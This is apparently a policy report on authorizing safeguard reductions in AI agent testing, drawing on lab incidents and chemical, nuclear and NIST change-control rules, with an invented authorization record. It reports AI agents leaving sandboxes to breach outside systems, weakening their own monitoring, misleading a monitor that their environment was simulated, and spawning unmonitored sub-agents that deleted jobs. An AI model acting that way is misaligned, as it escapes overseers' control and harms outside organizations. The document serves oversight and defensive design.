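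The institute, which had allowed the connection deliberately, still found its incident sooner than Anthropic did in the Irregular evaluations. It reported the incident publicly on 4 August, ten days after the test began, whereas Anthropic took months to learn that its models had reached the internet. Knowing about the connection probably helped the institute, because it gave staff a reason to look at how agents used it. The size of the test also helped, since 122 runs are much easier to go through than 141,000.

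### An exemption that spread to 50,000 people

Anthropic's contractor gap involved people rather than agents. AI companies pay contractors to converse with models and judge the answers, and use the results in training. Anthropic runs this work on what it calls human feedback platforms. In May 2025, it first released models with classifiers designed to block help with biological weapons, but those classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms until April 2026.

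Anthropic disclosed this in its August 2026 Risk Report, a periodic assessment of the dangers its models pose. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives the most detailed account of the passage. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted the people with access, and Anthropic conceded that many vendors' screening could not have stopped even the less capable attackers it plans for.

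The cause was a flag, a marker that changes how the software treats a request. Anthropic had meant it for internal use only, but traffic from the platforms also carried it. The flag turned off both blocking and logging, so when a conversation would have triggered a classifier, the system recorded nothing and sent nothing to a reviewer.

Anthropic's plan for its safeguards allowed some users to have models whose output the classifiers did not restrict, and an exemption for internal work fits that plan. This was therefore not simply a forgotten setting. Somebody had decided that there would be exemptions, but the group this one applied to drifted. A record stating that internal staff were exempt would have described the intention accurately, but nearly everyone who benefited was not internal staff.

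Anthropic's formal risk assessment did not catch the mistake. The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published while the gap was open, listed real-time classifiers among the company's protections. Anthropic now says that the assessment "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Reviewers could therefore have missed the gap even if they had carefully examined every system on their list. Anthropic has since raised its rating of the risk its models posed in February from very low to low.

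### What the search of old conversations could establish

Anthropic had no log of classifier flags, so it had to go back to the stored conversations. It used another model, Claude Sonnet 5, to search everything people had written during the affected period for harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these on the same infrastructure. Red-teaming, in which people try to draw prohibited answers out of a model, accounted for 378 of the remaining 440, leaving 62.

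Staff read all 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a few conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short and it believes building such a weapon would take sustained help.

The review is reassuring about the 62 but less so about the red-teaming. In a footnote, Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 a dangerous person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Someone in that role could have asked for prohibited material as part of the job. Staff read only about 8% of the flagged red-teaming transcripts. If one in twenty of the flagged transcripts (about 19) had been concerning, a random sample of 30 would still have missed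 all of them about a fifth of the time.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi criticized the argument from short conversations. He agreed that sustained help is more dangerous but thought a single exchange could matter a good deal to someone stuck on one particular problem. He accepted the company's overall rating of the biological risk as low for now. The mistake itself bothered him, as did how long such mistakes last and how many people they affect.

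Anthropic drew a similar lesson, writing that the discovery suggested an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". A similar issue had already turned up on the same platforms. In April 2026, after an outside tip, the company confirmed that a few contractors had obtained a key that gave them access to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included the advanced model Mythos Preview, without biological classifiers. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it had been open for several weeks. Like the UK institute's one hour, the 90 minutes excludes the time before anyone responsible knew about the problem.

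### Who may change a monitor

The contractor gap lasted as long as it did partly because one flag controlled both the classifier and its log. Letting a red-teamer receive answers that a classifier would normally block does not require turning off the log. If logging had stayed on, flagged conversations from outside vendors would have started to accumulate in May 2025, and a reviewer could have asked why the classifier was not blocking them.

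In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the monitoring meant to oversee them. If an agent can do this, a lack of alarms is no longer evidence that it stayed within its limits. Someone outside the run must therefore control changes to the monitor, using credentials that the agent cannot reach. The person running the test should not have sole control either, since that person has an interest in avoiding interruptions.

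According to thezvi, Anthropic acknowledged in August that its monitoring of internal use misses some agent activity and that there are simple ways to disable it. Anthropic left the details out of the public version of its report, partly to keep them out of future models' training data. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the system in February and March and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

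People can also remove monitoring without realizing it, as in an incident from the same Risk Report. An Anthropic employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on computers with access to very sensitive resources. According to ai.rud.is, old instructions caused the agent to start more agents with their permission checks turned off, and these were not monitored either. One of them deleted a large number of computing jobs, which is how staff learned about the agents.

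Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this. It says controls it has since added would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the permission checks. Whoever wrote the old instructions may have had a sound reason, but the instructions had no expiry date, so they continued to apply on a system where nobody had considered their effect.

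The table sets out how people lowered each barrier and how long the consequences took to surface.

| Case | Type of weakening | Record | Discovery | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Irregular: safeguards off | Deliberate, as standard practice | Anthropic's July account names no approver | Known from the start | None |
| Anthropic and Irregular: open internet connection | Drift between two companies | The prompt stated that there was no connection | Anthropic's search after OpenAI's disclosure, then the preparation of files for METR | About three months for the April breach, seven for the January breach |
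| UK institute: internet access on, classifiers off | Two deliberate changes at once | Access was intentional; OpenAI says the agents had no explicit rules for using it | The institute's own investigation | Ten days at most |
| Anthropic's contractors: no biological classifiers | Internal exemption that spread to outsiders | The flag also stopped the logging, and the February risk assessment left out the platforms | Anthropic searched stored conversations afterwards | About eleven months |
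| Anthropic employee's agents: no permission checks or monitoring | Old instructions still in force | No monitoring record | Staff noticed the deleted jobs | Until the damage occurred |

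## How do other hazardous industries authorize the removal of a safeguard?

Chemical plants and nuclear reactors sometimes run with a safeguard altered or missing, and U.S. operators have followed written rules for these changes for decades. A chemical company approves its own changes, while a reactor owner may approve small ones but needs its regulator's permission for larger ones. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of security controls for government computer systems and leaves each organization to fill in many of the names and deadlines.

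### Chemical plants

The chemical rule dates from *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992), issued by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator of workplace safety. It applies to sites that hold more than set amounts of dangerous chemicals, such as 10,000 pounds of a flammable liquid. The current text is in *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations.

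Employers must have a written procedure for "management of change". It covers any change to chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures, except a "replacement in kind", which is a replacement that satisfies the design specification. A worker can replace a worn valve without a review only if the new valve meets the same specification. A new way of working also counts as a change, even if the equipment stays the same.

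Before any change, the employer must address the change's technical basis, its effect on safety and health, any changes to operating procedures, the time period it needs, and who has to authorize it. The rule sets no maximum period, but the employer has to consider how long a change should last. Nobody seems to have done that for the old instructions that left an Anthropic employee's agents unmonitored.

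The employer also decides who approves the change, and the rule does not require the approver to be independent of the people who want it. Before restarting a plant after a significant modification, the employer must also confirm that the equipment matches its design, that safety procedures are in place and that the operators have been trained. A similar check of the paperwork against the actual system would have helped Anthropic and Irregular, whose prompt described a sealed network that did not exist.

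To keep safety documents from going out of date, the rule also requires employers to certify every year that their operating procedures are current and accurate. At least every five years, a team must update the hazard analysis to match the current plant. Employers must tell maintenance contractors about known hazards, and contractors must report any hazards that their own work creates or uncovers.

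Welding near a dangerous process needs a separate permit that states the dates and the object to be welded. The employer must keep this permit only until the work ends. A laboratory that discarded its records that soon would have little to consult if, like Anthropic, it discovered a breach months later.

The employer doesn't have to ask OSHA before making a change or send OSHA the paperwork. Employees and their representatives have a right to see the hazard analyses, which gives the people most at risk a way to object. Hugging Face and the other organizations that AI agents broke into were outsiders, so a right limited to employees would not have helped them.

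### Nuclear reactors

The nuclear rule, in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, uses a reactor's final safety analysis report as its baseline, which describes the plant, how operators run it and the accidents its designers analyzed. A change, including a removal, falls under the rule if it affects what equipment is designed to do, how operators control it, or the analysis showing that it will work.

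The rule also requires the owner to evaluate a test that uses equipment outside the limits in the safety report, or in a way that conflicts with the report's analyses, even if nobody modifies the plant. A similar provision would cover AI tests that run in a laboratory's ordinary research setup without anyone changing a setting.

The owner compares the proposal with eight criteria. If the proposal meets any of them, the owner must get a license amendment from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) before going ahead. Four criteria concern "more than a minimal increase" in the likelihood or consequences of accidents and malfunctions that the safety report already covers. Two concern the possibility of an accident of a different type or a malfunction with a different result.

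The other two criteria are stricter. Owners need the NRC's permission for any change that would exceed or alter a design limit for the barriers that contain radioactive material, however small they believe the added risk to be. An AI laboratory could likewise send every change to network isolation to a higher approver, while letting a test team adjust less important settings. Owners also need permission to depart from the method of analysis in the safety report, unless the results are cautious or essentially unchanged. This makes it harder to get a change approved by choosing a more favorable calculation.

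If no criterion applies and the license's technical specifications can stay as they are, the owner may proceed without NRC approval but must record why approval wasn't needed. At least every 24 months, the owner sends the NRC a brief description of these changes and tests, with a summary of each evaluation. The owner must keep records of plant changes until the license ends and records of tests for five years. The NRC's *10 CFR 50.59 Changes, Tests and Experiments* (2001) gives inspectors guidance on which proposals need a recorded evaluation and which need prior approval.

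The NRC proposed loosening the rule in 2026. According to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp*, the change would let owners use numerical risk estimates to show that an increase is minimal. Owners with an acceptable program for checking their methods could also change some of those methods without NRC review. NRC chairman Ho Nieh said the wider proposal "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". Numerical estimates could make approvals less dependent on opinion, but AI laboratories have much less operating experience than reactor owners to base them on.

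### Government computer systems

NIST's catalogue of controls, Special Publication 800-53, covers the settings most like those an AI laboratory changes. FedRAMP, the US government's program for assessing the security of cloud services, reproduces the relevant controls in *Configuration Management (CM)*.

An organization first records a baseline configuration. Under control CM-3, it decides which types of change need approval, reviews each proposal, documents the decision and keeps the record for a period it chooses. A designated group oversees the process. NIST's explanation, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-3*, mentions boards that review and approve proposals. It also includes unscheduled and unauthorized changes among those the organization has to manage.

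CM-4 requires an analysis of the effects on security and privacy before anyone makes the change. CM-5 restricts who can make it. Under one of NIST's optional additions to these controls, software blocks a change until the designated people have approved it. A laboratory could do this with the setting that turns off a classifier, though a chemical plant can't easily do it with a pipe. Another requires staff to verify after a change that the affected controls still work as intended.

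Dual authorization, an addition to CM-5, requires two qualified people to carry out a change, according to an older version of NIST's explanation on STIG Viewer. Both need enough skill to tell whether the change correctly implements what was approved, but they do not have to judge whether the approval was wise. In Anthropic's contractor case, a second person might have noticed that the exemption flag applied to outside contractors, but would have had no reason to question the exemption for internal staff.

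Organizations can meet demanding security standards without dual authorization. None of FedRAMP's classes of requirements includes it, and neither do NIST's low, moderate or high baselines, according to myctrl.tools, an online guide to NIST's catalogue of controls. FedRAMP's classes also include neither regular reviews to find unauthorized changes nor a separate baseline for test environments. A separate baseline would require a laboratory to record its ordinary research setup, including any missing safeguards.

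| | Chemical plants (29 CFR 1910.119) | Nuclear reactors (10 CFR 50.59) | Computer systems (NIST SP 800-53) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a review | Any change except a replacement in kind | A change that affects a design function, or a test outside the analyzed limits | The types of change that the organization has listed |
| Analysis beforehand | Technical basis; effect on safety and health | Eight criteria, measured against the safety report | Effect on security and privacy |
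| Who approves | Whoever the employer's procedure names | The owner, or the NRC if any criterion applies | Whoever the organization names |
| Limit on temporary changes | The employer must consider the period needed; no maximum | None in the rule | None in CM-3 to CM-5 |
| Record | Written procedure; updated safety information and operating procedures | Written evaluation, kept for five years or until the license ends | Decisions and changes, kept for a period the organization sets |
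| What an outside authority sees | Nothing in advance | Amendment requests for larger changes; summaries of the rest at least every 24 months | Nothing under these controls; FedRAMP has separate rules on notifying it of significant changes |

### Flixborough, 1974

On 27 March 1974, staff at the Nypro works in Flixborough, England, found that one of six chemical reactors was cracked and leaking. The reactors were large steel vessels containing hot, pressurized cyclohexane, a liquid similar to gasoline. At a meeting the next morning, they decided to remove the damaged reactor, connect the reactors on either side of it with a pipe and restart the plant.

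*The Flixborough disaster* (Department of Employment, 1975), the report of the official court of inquiry, states that the court could not establish who had suggested the bypass. The people at the meeting saw it as a routine plumbing job and wanted to resume production as soon as possible. Only one of them was seriously concerned about restarting before anyone had found the cause of the crack or inspected the other reactors.

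The openings were 28 inches wide, but the largest suitable pipe on site was 20 inches. Staff calculated that this pipe could carry the flow and, if straight, withstand the pressure. But the reactors stood at different heights, so the pipe needed bends, and nobody calculated the forces the bends would create. The only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor. The manufacturer of the flexible joints at either end had published a guide showing that such a pipe needed proper support, but the engineers did not consult it.

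The plant was running again by 4 a.m. on 1 April. On 1 June the bypass broke, and the escaping vapor exploded, killing 28 people on the site and injuring 36. It was a Saturday, and the court thought there would have been many more casualties on an ordinary working day.

Staff had pressurized the bypass to 9 kg/cm² to look for leaks, slightly above the working pressure of 8.8 but below the 11 at which the plant's safety valves opened. They did not do a strength test to the British Standard, which would have gone above 11. The court concluded that such a test would almost certainly have broken the pipe and averted the disaster. HSE's *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974*, a summary by Britain's safety regulator, states that no pressure testing took place, which is accurate only for strength tests.

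Today's chemical rule would have required Nypro to consider the technical basis for the bypass, because a bent pipe is not a replacement in kind for a reactor. But a form might not have been enough. The works engineer had left and Nypro had not replaced him, so no mechanical engineer on site had the qualifications and authority to insist on the necessary precautions. Staff who thought the bypass was an ordinary plumbing job could have filled in all five points in good faith. They could have called an outside engineer, who later told the court that he would have insisted on inspecting the other reactors first.

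The court thought that the wish to restart had led people to overlook the danger, but it found no evidence that Nypro had put production before safety. It recommended that companies design, build and test modifications to the same standards as the original plant. It also recommended that, after a significant modification to a pressurized system, someone the authorities recognize as competent inspect and test the system before it runs again.

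### Piper Alpha, 1988

Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, had the paperwork that Flixborough lacked. Workers needed a permit for each maintenance job. Oil & Gas Journal (1990) explains that platforms issue these permits from a central point so that jobs do not conflict.

The Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), which condenses the findings of Lord Cullen's public inquiry, describes two permits that applied to the same pump on 6 July 1988, one for repairing it and one for testing its safety valve. Workers had removed the valve and loosely fitted a cover over the opening. When they could not finish by the end of the shift, their supervisor suspended the valve permit and returned it to the control room without telling the operations staff. At the shift change, people discussed the pump but not the valve, and the logs did not mention the valve either.

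The two permits did not refer to each other, and staff had probably filed them in different places. According to Loss Prevention Bulletin (2018), a planned overhaul of the pump had not yet begun. When the other pump failed later that day, the control room knew only about the repair permit and had the first pump returned to service. The inquiry concluded that a leak from the loose cover most likely caused the first explosion. Loss Prevention Bulletin puts the leak at as little as 30 kg over 30 seconds. Of the 226 people on board, 165 died, along with two rescuers.

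The lapse was one of many. Permits often lacked signatures, and operations staff often signed off jobs without inspecting the site. The inquiry found that people "knowingly and flagrantly disregarded" the procedure. Managers did not check the system independently and took the absence of bad reports to mean that it was working, even though a senior technician had raised concerns at the company's headquarters earlier that year. The energy secretary told Parliament that the permit system had also broken down in an earlier accident, which killed a worker and for which the courts fined the operator, Occidental (Hansard, 1990).

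Staff on Piper Alpha had also deliberately reduced a safeguard. They switched the diesel fire pumps from automatic to manual to protect divers, although a 1983 audit had recommended ending the practice. After the explosion, nobody could reach the pumps to start them. Even with water, the sprinklers might have done little, because tests in May had found about half the heads in the worst-hit module blocked. Protecting divers was a good reason to change the pumps, so someone reviewing only that decision might have accepted it, but a reviewer who also looked at the sprinklers would have seen how little fire protection remained.

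Cullen's main recommendation was that each operator prepare a safety case, a formal assessment of an installation's hazards and how the company controls them. A new installation would not be allowed to start work until the regulator had accepted its safety case. Operators would also have to audit their own safety management regularly, and the regulator would review those audits.

### How strong the evidence is

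The inquiries give good evidence that poor control of changes can cause disasters, but much weaker evidence of how many accidents good control prevents. The Flixborough court based its finding about the missed test on known pressures and experiments with similar pipes, but it was still judging what would have happened in one accident. Some well-qualified experts believed that a different pipe had burst first. The court examined their theory at length and rejected it because it required a long series of improbable events.

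Neither inquiry based its conclusion on a comparison of accident rates at sites with and without change control. Such comparisons are difficult because major accidents are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a plant without change control has a major accident once in 1,000 years on average, and that change control halves the rate. Over ten years, a group of 100 plants without it would have a 37% chance of no major accident, compared with 61% for 100 plants with it. A decade without a major accident in either group would therefore be weak evidence about whether change control worked.

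AI laboratories could get better evidence about less serious failures because they can repeat a test many times. If a model goes out of bounds as often as Mythos 5 did in the UK AI Security Institute's test, a few dozen more runs could show whether a new control made a large difference. Laboratories would need far more runs to measure an improvement on failures as rare as those Anthropic found in its July review.

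Piper Alpha is also evidence against relying on a procedure just because it exists. After the inquiry, Trevor Evans of the Institution of Chemical Engineers warned companies not to treat a permit system as a "charm", according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Industry Embraces Cullen Report Recommendations*. Occidental's managers could have found the missing signatures by reading a sample of permits and visiting a few jobs.

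### Where AI tests differ

A successful check before a test is weaker evidence for an AI sandbox than for a pipe, because an agent that fails to get past one barrier may try another. At Flixborough, an engineer could have calculated in advance that the pressure would push on the joints with a force of about 38 tonnes. OpenAI made three attempts to reach outside addresses through its rebuilt package service, and all three failed, but its agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart. Staff therefore have to keep checking while the agents run. NIST's optional controls come closest to meeting this need, because they include automatic responses to unauthorized changes. The chemical and nuclear rules have no provision for equipment that alters its own safeguards.

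Test settings also change far more often than a plant does, so a laboratory could not write a separate nuclear-style evaluation for every run. It could instead approve a type of test once and treat later runs within the same limits as replacements in kind. But a new model should count as a change even if every other setting stays the same, because the models in the UK test behaved differently from one another.

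The nuclear reporting schedule would also be too slow. The warning signs at OpenAI appeared only weeks before the Hugging Face breach, and a regulator that received summaries every two years might have learned of them long after the breach.

The nuclear criteria are even harder to copy because they depend on a list of accidents that engineers have already analyzed, and developers know much less about how agents fail. In Anthropic's contractor case, someone who checked the missing classifiers against the February risk assessment would have found no analysis of the danger. A laboratory could follow the nuclear rule and require higher approval whenever a test might produce a new type of accident. But almost every test of a new and more capable model might meet that condition, leaving the higher approvers little time for the most dangerous tests.

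Knowledge of the hazard was also incomplete at Flixborough, where the court noted a "marked scarcity of information" about how vapor clouds explode in the open air. The plant's staff could still have tested the pipe properly or asked a mechanical engineer about it, and workers on Piper Alpha could have told the next shift that the valve was missing without a theory of explosions. Similarly, a laboratory can check that a supposedly sealed network is sealed, and tell its on-call staff which safeguards are off, even if it cannot predict what an agent will do.

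## What should a written authorization contain, and how is it enforced?

An authorization record describes how a test should be set up for a single safeguard reduction. It lists what the laboratory is removing and why, which limits remain, who agreed, and when the permission ends. The laboratory needs this record before anyone can check that the network is sealed or tell on-call staff which safeguards are off. It also has to set up its computers to block any run that falls outside the record, because a document cannot stop a test by itself.

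### From request to restoration

The team that wants to lower a safeguard submits a request that names the safeguard and the question the test should answer. The team then assesses what the agent could still reach, what damage it could do there, and how often the same or similar models have gone out of bounds. In the UK AI Security Institute's July test, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five, according to the run counts in the institute's *Incident Report*. Assuming that the runs were split equally among the seven models would have given a rate of one in two.

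Next, a reviewer from outside the team checks the analysis and suggests changes, and an approver decides. In October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary guidance on preventing and handling incidents in AI training and testing. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies recommend starting or resuming runs only if senior leadership is satisfied with the risk. One risk assessment can cover several runs, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. A laboratory could therefore write one record for an evaluation with thousands of runs.

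Just before launching an approved test, staff compare the actual setup with the authorization record. If the two differ, staff correct the setup or go back to the approver before starting. Any later change to the model, the perimeter or the number of runs needs an amendment, which goes through the same steps.

When the record expires, staff restore the baseline and check that it is back in place. They can check a classifier by sending a request it should block. They also revoke the test's credentials and delete its machines so that later agents find nothing left behind. The cleanup may have to extend beyond the laboratory. In the UK test, one agent left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub about accounts and files it had created there, and AISI found that later agents discovered and used them. The laboratory keeps the expired record in case a breach is discovered later.

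### What each field is for

The **model version** identifies the exact checkpoint (a copy of the model saved at one point in its training), the prompt, and the software that connects the model to its tools. Closely related models can behave very differently. When Anthropic recreated parts of its incidents in a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 about 30%. Anthropic is unsure how well these results apply to real systems, but the difference is a further reason to treat a new model as a change.

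The **baseline** entry identifies the approved version of the settings, and the **barrier removed** entry describes the difference from that version. Blocking and logging should have separate lines because a single setting turned off both in Anthropic's contractor case.

The team also has to explain **why a smaller reduction would not be enough**. A team could easily fill this field with a general statement about measuring full capability, so it should list the narrower options it tried or considered. The UK's AISI had at least one alternative to open internet access, because it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations.

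**Systems and shared services still reachable** include those an agent can reach only through another system or service, by routes OpenAI calls "transitive paths". The record should therefore list what each service can contact and which credentials the agents hold for it.

A list like this also helps people respond to an incident. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* describes a May 2026 workshop with more than 400 participants from government, industry and elsewhere. Its report stressed detailed records of models, agents, infrastructure, identities and outside dependencies. Participants also noted that isolating one machine may not contain an agent with access to several connected services.

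The record should limit the **number of runs**, since each run gives an agent another chance to find a gap. It should also limit how many runs take place at once, because agents running together may be able to help one another.

**Compensating controls** are extra protections that make up for the missing barrier. Each needs proof that it works, with a date, a method and a result. Many of these controls are AI models. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reported that METR's president, Chris Painter, had told Congress that frontier companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain models under test. Painter attributed this to the volume of data. The US agencies warn against relying on AI systems alone, and one monitor at Anthropic has already accepted a model's false reasoning that its environment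 was simulated. At least one compensating control should therefore be one that an agent cannot talk its way past, such as a firewall.

**Stop conditions** are events that end a run or the whole test. A person or program can check for "contact with any system not listed in this record", but "suspicious behavior" is too vague for someone on call at night. The agencies' guidance calls for shutdown policies that also cover monitor outages and tampering, according to The Vanguard USA. The agent needs a way to stop too, since one of Anthropic's models broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task.

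The **approver** and the **reviewer** are named people, because a team name does not show who made the decision. The **dissent** field records any objection and the approver's answer, so the next approver knows about the concern. The **expiry** field sets a time and a number of runs, and the permission ends when either limit is reached.

### A worked example

The laboratory, model and figures in this example are invented. The laboratory wants to know how well its unreleased model K-7 can exploit software flaws, so that it can decide how strong the classifier on the public version must be. The evaluation has 200 tasks. The table lists the approver and reviewer by role, but a real record would name them. The second column shows the record as first approved, and the third shows what changed when the team later asked for package downloads.

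| Field | Original record, approved 6 November | Amendment, approved 13 November |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | K-7, checkpoint 14, with agent software 3.2 | Unchanged |
| Baseline | Cyber-test settings, version 9: classifier on, live monitor on, no internet | Version 9 with the original reduction |
| Barrier removed | The classifier no longer blocks exploit-writing, but still logs it | The sandbox may contact one package server |
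| Why a smaller reduction would not do | The classifier stopped 31 of 40 trial runs; a looser setting still stopped 18 | Agents choose their own tools, so staff cannot install the right ones in advance |
| Systems still reachable | Simulated targets; a gateway to the model | The same, plus a read-only server with 400 packages, no outside connection and a fresh copy for each run |
| Number of runs | 600, with at most 20 at once | Still 600; only 90 may use the package server |
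| Compensating controls and proof | Monitor caught 60 of 60 staged violations; 25 of 25 outside connections failed; K-7 failed to escape a copy of the sandbox in 48 hours | Monitor caught 40 of 40 staged misuses of the server; attempts to write to it failed; connection tests repeated; escape test repeated for 24 hours |
| Stop conditions | A run ends on contact with an unlisted system, interference with the monitor, or 60 seconds without a monitor signal; a second event within a day ends all runs | The same, plus any attempt to write to the package server |
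| Approver | Head of research | Head of research |
| Reviewer | Security engineer from another department | The same engineer |
| Dissent | The reviewer wanted 200 runs at most; the approver allowed 600, with a check of the logs after 200 | The test leader expects the fixed set of packages to understate K-7's ability; the approver requires a note of this beside the results |
| Expiry | 20 November at 18:00, or after 600 runs | Unchanged |

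The reviewer based the objection on a calculation. K-7 had tried once to go beyond its perimeter in 100 pilot runs, so 600 runs might produce about six attempts. The monitor had caught all 60 staged violations, but a monitor that misses one violation in 20 would still catch 60 in a row about 5% of the time (0.95^60). At that miss rate, the expected number of missed attempts in 600 runs would be 600 × 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.3, and the chance of at least one would be about 26%.

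One event in 100 runs is also weak evidence about K-7. If K-7 went out of bounds as often as Mythos 5 did in the UK test, it would make about 120 attempts in 600 runs, and the same monitor would miss about six. The monitor alone therefore cannot justify the test. The approver agreed to 600 runs because an attempt that got past the monitor would still have to get through a sealed network. The check after 200 runs let the laboratory see early whether the pilot rate was holding up.

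Halfway through, after 300 runs, the team finds that 30 of the remaining 100 tasks need software packages that the sandbox does not have. The laboratory had checked before launch that every task could be solved, but the people who wrote these 30 had solved them on their own computers, where the packages were installed. Checking the tasks inside the sandbox would have revealed the problem before the record was approved.

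The team asks for access to the laboratory's shared package service, which fetches software from the public internet. It points out that only 90 runs would use the service, so the chance of a missed attempt is about 4% by the same calculation as before. The reviewer replies that K-7's pilot runs took place in a sealed sandbox, so they cannot show how often K-7 would misuse a route to the outside. A missed attempt would also be more dangerous because the service connects to the internet.

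The approver rejects live access and allows a read-only server with copies of the packages that the task authors think an agent might need. Each run gets a fresh copy of the server, so agents cannot use it to leave messages for one another. The 30 affected tasks wait two days while staff build and test the server, and the other 70 continue under the original record.

The smaller reduction may make K-7's score on these tasks too low, because K-7 can use only the tools on the server, while a human attacker could download any tool. The test leader recorded this problem in their dissent. If the score matters for the release decision, the laboratory can make a new request with stronger controls.

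The amendment does not extend the expiry date, because a two-week permission could become permanent if every small change extended it. Switching to checkpoint 15 would need a new record, because the pilot runs and escape tests would no longer apply to the model in use.

### Tying the record to the machines

In their 2026 guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency recommend a written control policy together with "infrastructure for automated enforcement". "Super intelligence" is the government's term for highly capable AI.

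Enforcement can begin with the files that hold the test's settings. The laboratory keeps every version, so staff can see who changed what and when. The record includes a fingerprint of the approved version, a short code that a program computes from the file. Changing even one character in the file changes the fingerprint.

The scheduler, the program that assigns runs to computers, compares the settings and model of each submitted run with those in the record. It starts the run only if they match, the record is still valid and the approved number of runs has not been reached. In the invented example, it would not start run 601 or a run with checkpoint 15.

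A researcher who can start an agent without the scheduler can avoid this check. A check built into the service that runs the model is harder to avoid, because every agent has to send its requests there. Anthropic plans to add controls at this point for "internal inference", the running of models for its own staff. These should prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker mitigations than Anthropic now requires. Anthropic has not explained how the controls will work, or how an employee would get permission to use weaker mitigations on purpose, which is the case an authorization record is meant for.

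A second program also tests the live system, because a settings file can describe a sealed network while the actual network is open. Before launch and repeatedly during the test, the program tries to contact addresses that should be out of reach from inside the sandbox. It sends the results to a machine that the agent cannot access. OpenAI is adding "automated probers" to check regularly that its controls work as intended. The US agencies also suggest canaries, which detect an agent that has gained access outside its bounds. A canary could be a fake password stored somewhere the agent should never be able to look.

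If the live system differs from the record, the software should end the affected runs without waiting for a person, because staff who only receive warnings may dismiss them. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments (the tasks and simulated settings in which its models learn) for about a month and required them to meet an agreed specification. It flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as broken tasks and misconfiguration, and allowed them back only after repairs. But in some cases reviewers dismissed correct flags as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. A team waiting for the results of an expensive evaluation would be under similar pressure to dismiss warnings.

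Permission should also end automatically. The scheduler could give each run a temporary credential that keeps the classifier off and stops working when the record expires, so the classifier comes back on even if somebody forgets about the test. Anthropic's exemption for internal staff did not end automatically, and the classifiers stayed off for its contractors for eleven months.

On-call staff should not have to search for the record during an emergency. Each alert can link to it, with the perimeter and stop conditions at the top. Staff also need a quick way to act on the alert. OpenAI is developing tools that halt evaluations by type of workload, agent or task. It is also working on a way to end an evaluation automatically if paged staff do not respond within a short time.

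The agent must not be able to change the record, the scheduler or the test programs. It needs to know the limits of its task, but a description of how the monitor works could help it avoid detection.

These controls take engineering time and will sometimes block a harmless run because of a trivial change, such as a new log format. A laboratory could reduce these interruptions by comparing only the settings that affect containment. Someone would then have to decide which settings those are, and staff do not always recognize them, as OpenAI's accidental gaps showed.

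### Anthropic's practices of August 2026

On 31 August, Anthropic published testing practices that cover much of the technical content of such a record. It asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to them, and it says it also follows them internally. External cyber evaluations have resumed under these practices. Customers who use models with the normal safeguards do not have to follow them.

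By default, a cyber evaluation runs in a hardened sandbox without internet access. The only outside connection is to the model, and the keys for that connection stay outside the sandbox. Testers verify this configuration before every evaluation. If an evaluation needs the internet, Anthropic works with the testers to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of scope. This is a better test than whether internet access would be useful, because it depends on evidence of how well the monitoring works.

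Before the evaluation, the model under test looks for weaknesses in its own sandbox. It examines the configuration, then tries to escape, and is instructed to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise it closely, and the sandbox has no internet connection and ideally sits inside a second sandbox. Anthropic recommends doing this at length, because an evaluation may involve thousands of runs, and a few hours of failed attempts would be little evidence that the sandbox will hold through all of them.

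Testers must also confirm that each task can be solved in principle, since agents often try other methods when the intended one can't work. The UK test partly supports this rule. In some runs, AISI had misconfigured the prompt, which led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within its scope. But agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. The rule is also hard to apply to the most difficult tasks, because a laboratory may want to include problems that no model, and perhaps no person, has solved.

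Every prompt must list the targets, permitted actions and network limits. Anthropic wants these limits written as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment, because an instruction still applies if the network turns out to be open. A monitor given this scope watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout the run. If the model goes out of scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the exercise.

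| Part of a full record | What Anthropic's published practices contain |
|---|---|
| Model version | The model under test probes the sandbox; no rule about recording its version |
| Baseline | Hardened sandbox with no internet access |
| Barrier removed and reason | A general reason for reducing cyber safeguards, but no reason for each test |
| Systems still reachable | Only the model by default; limits stated in every prompt |
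| Number of runs | No maximum; long sandbox testing advised |
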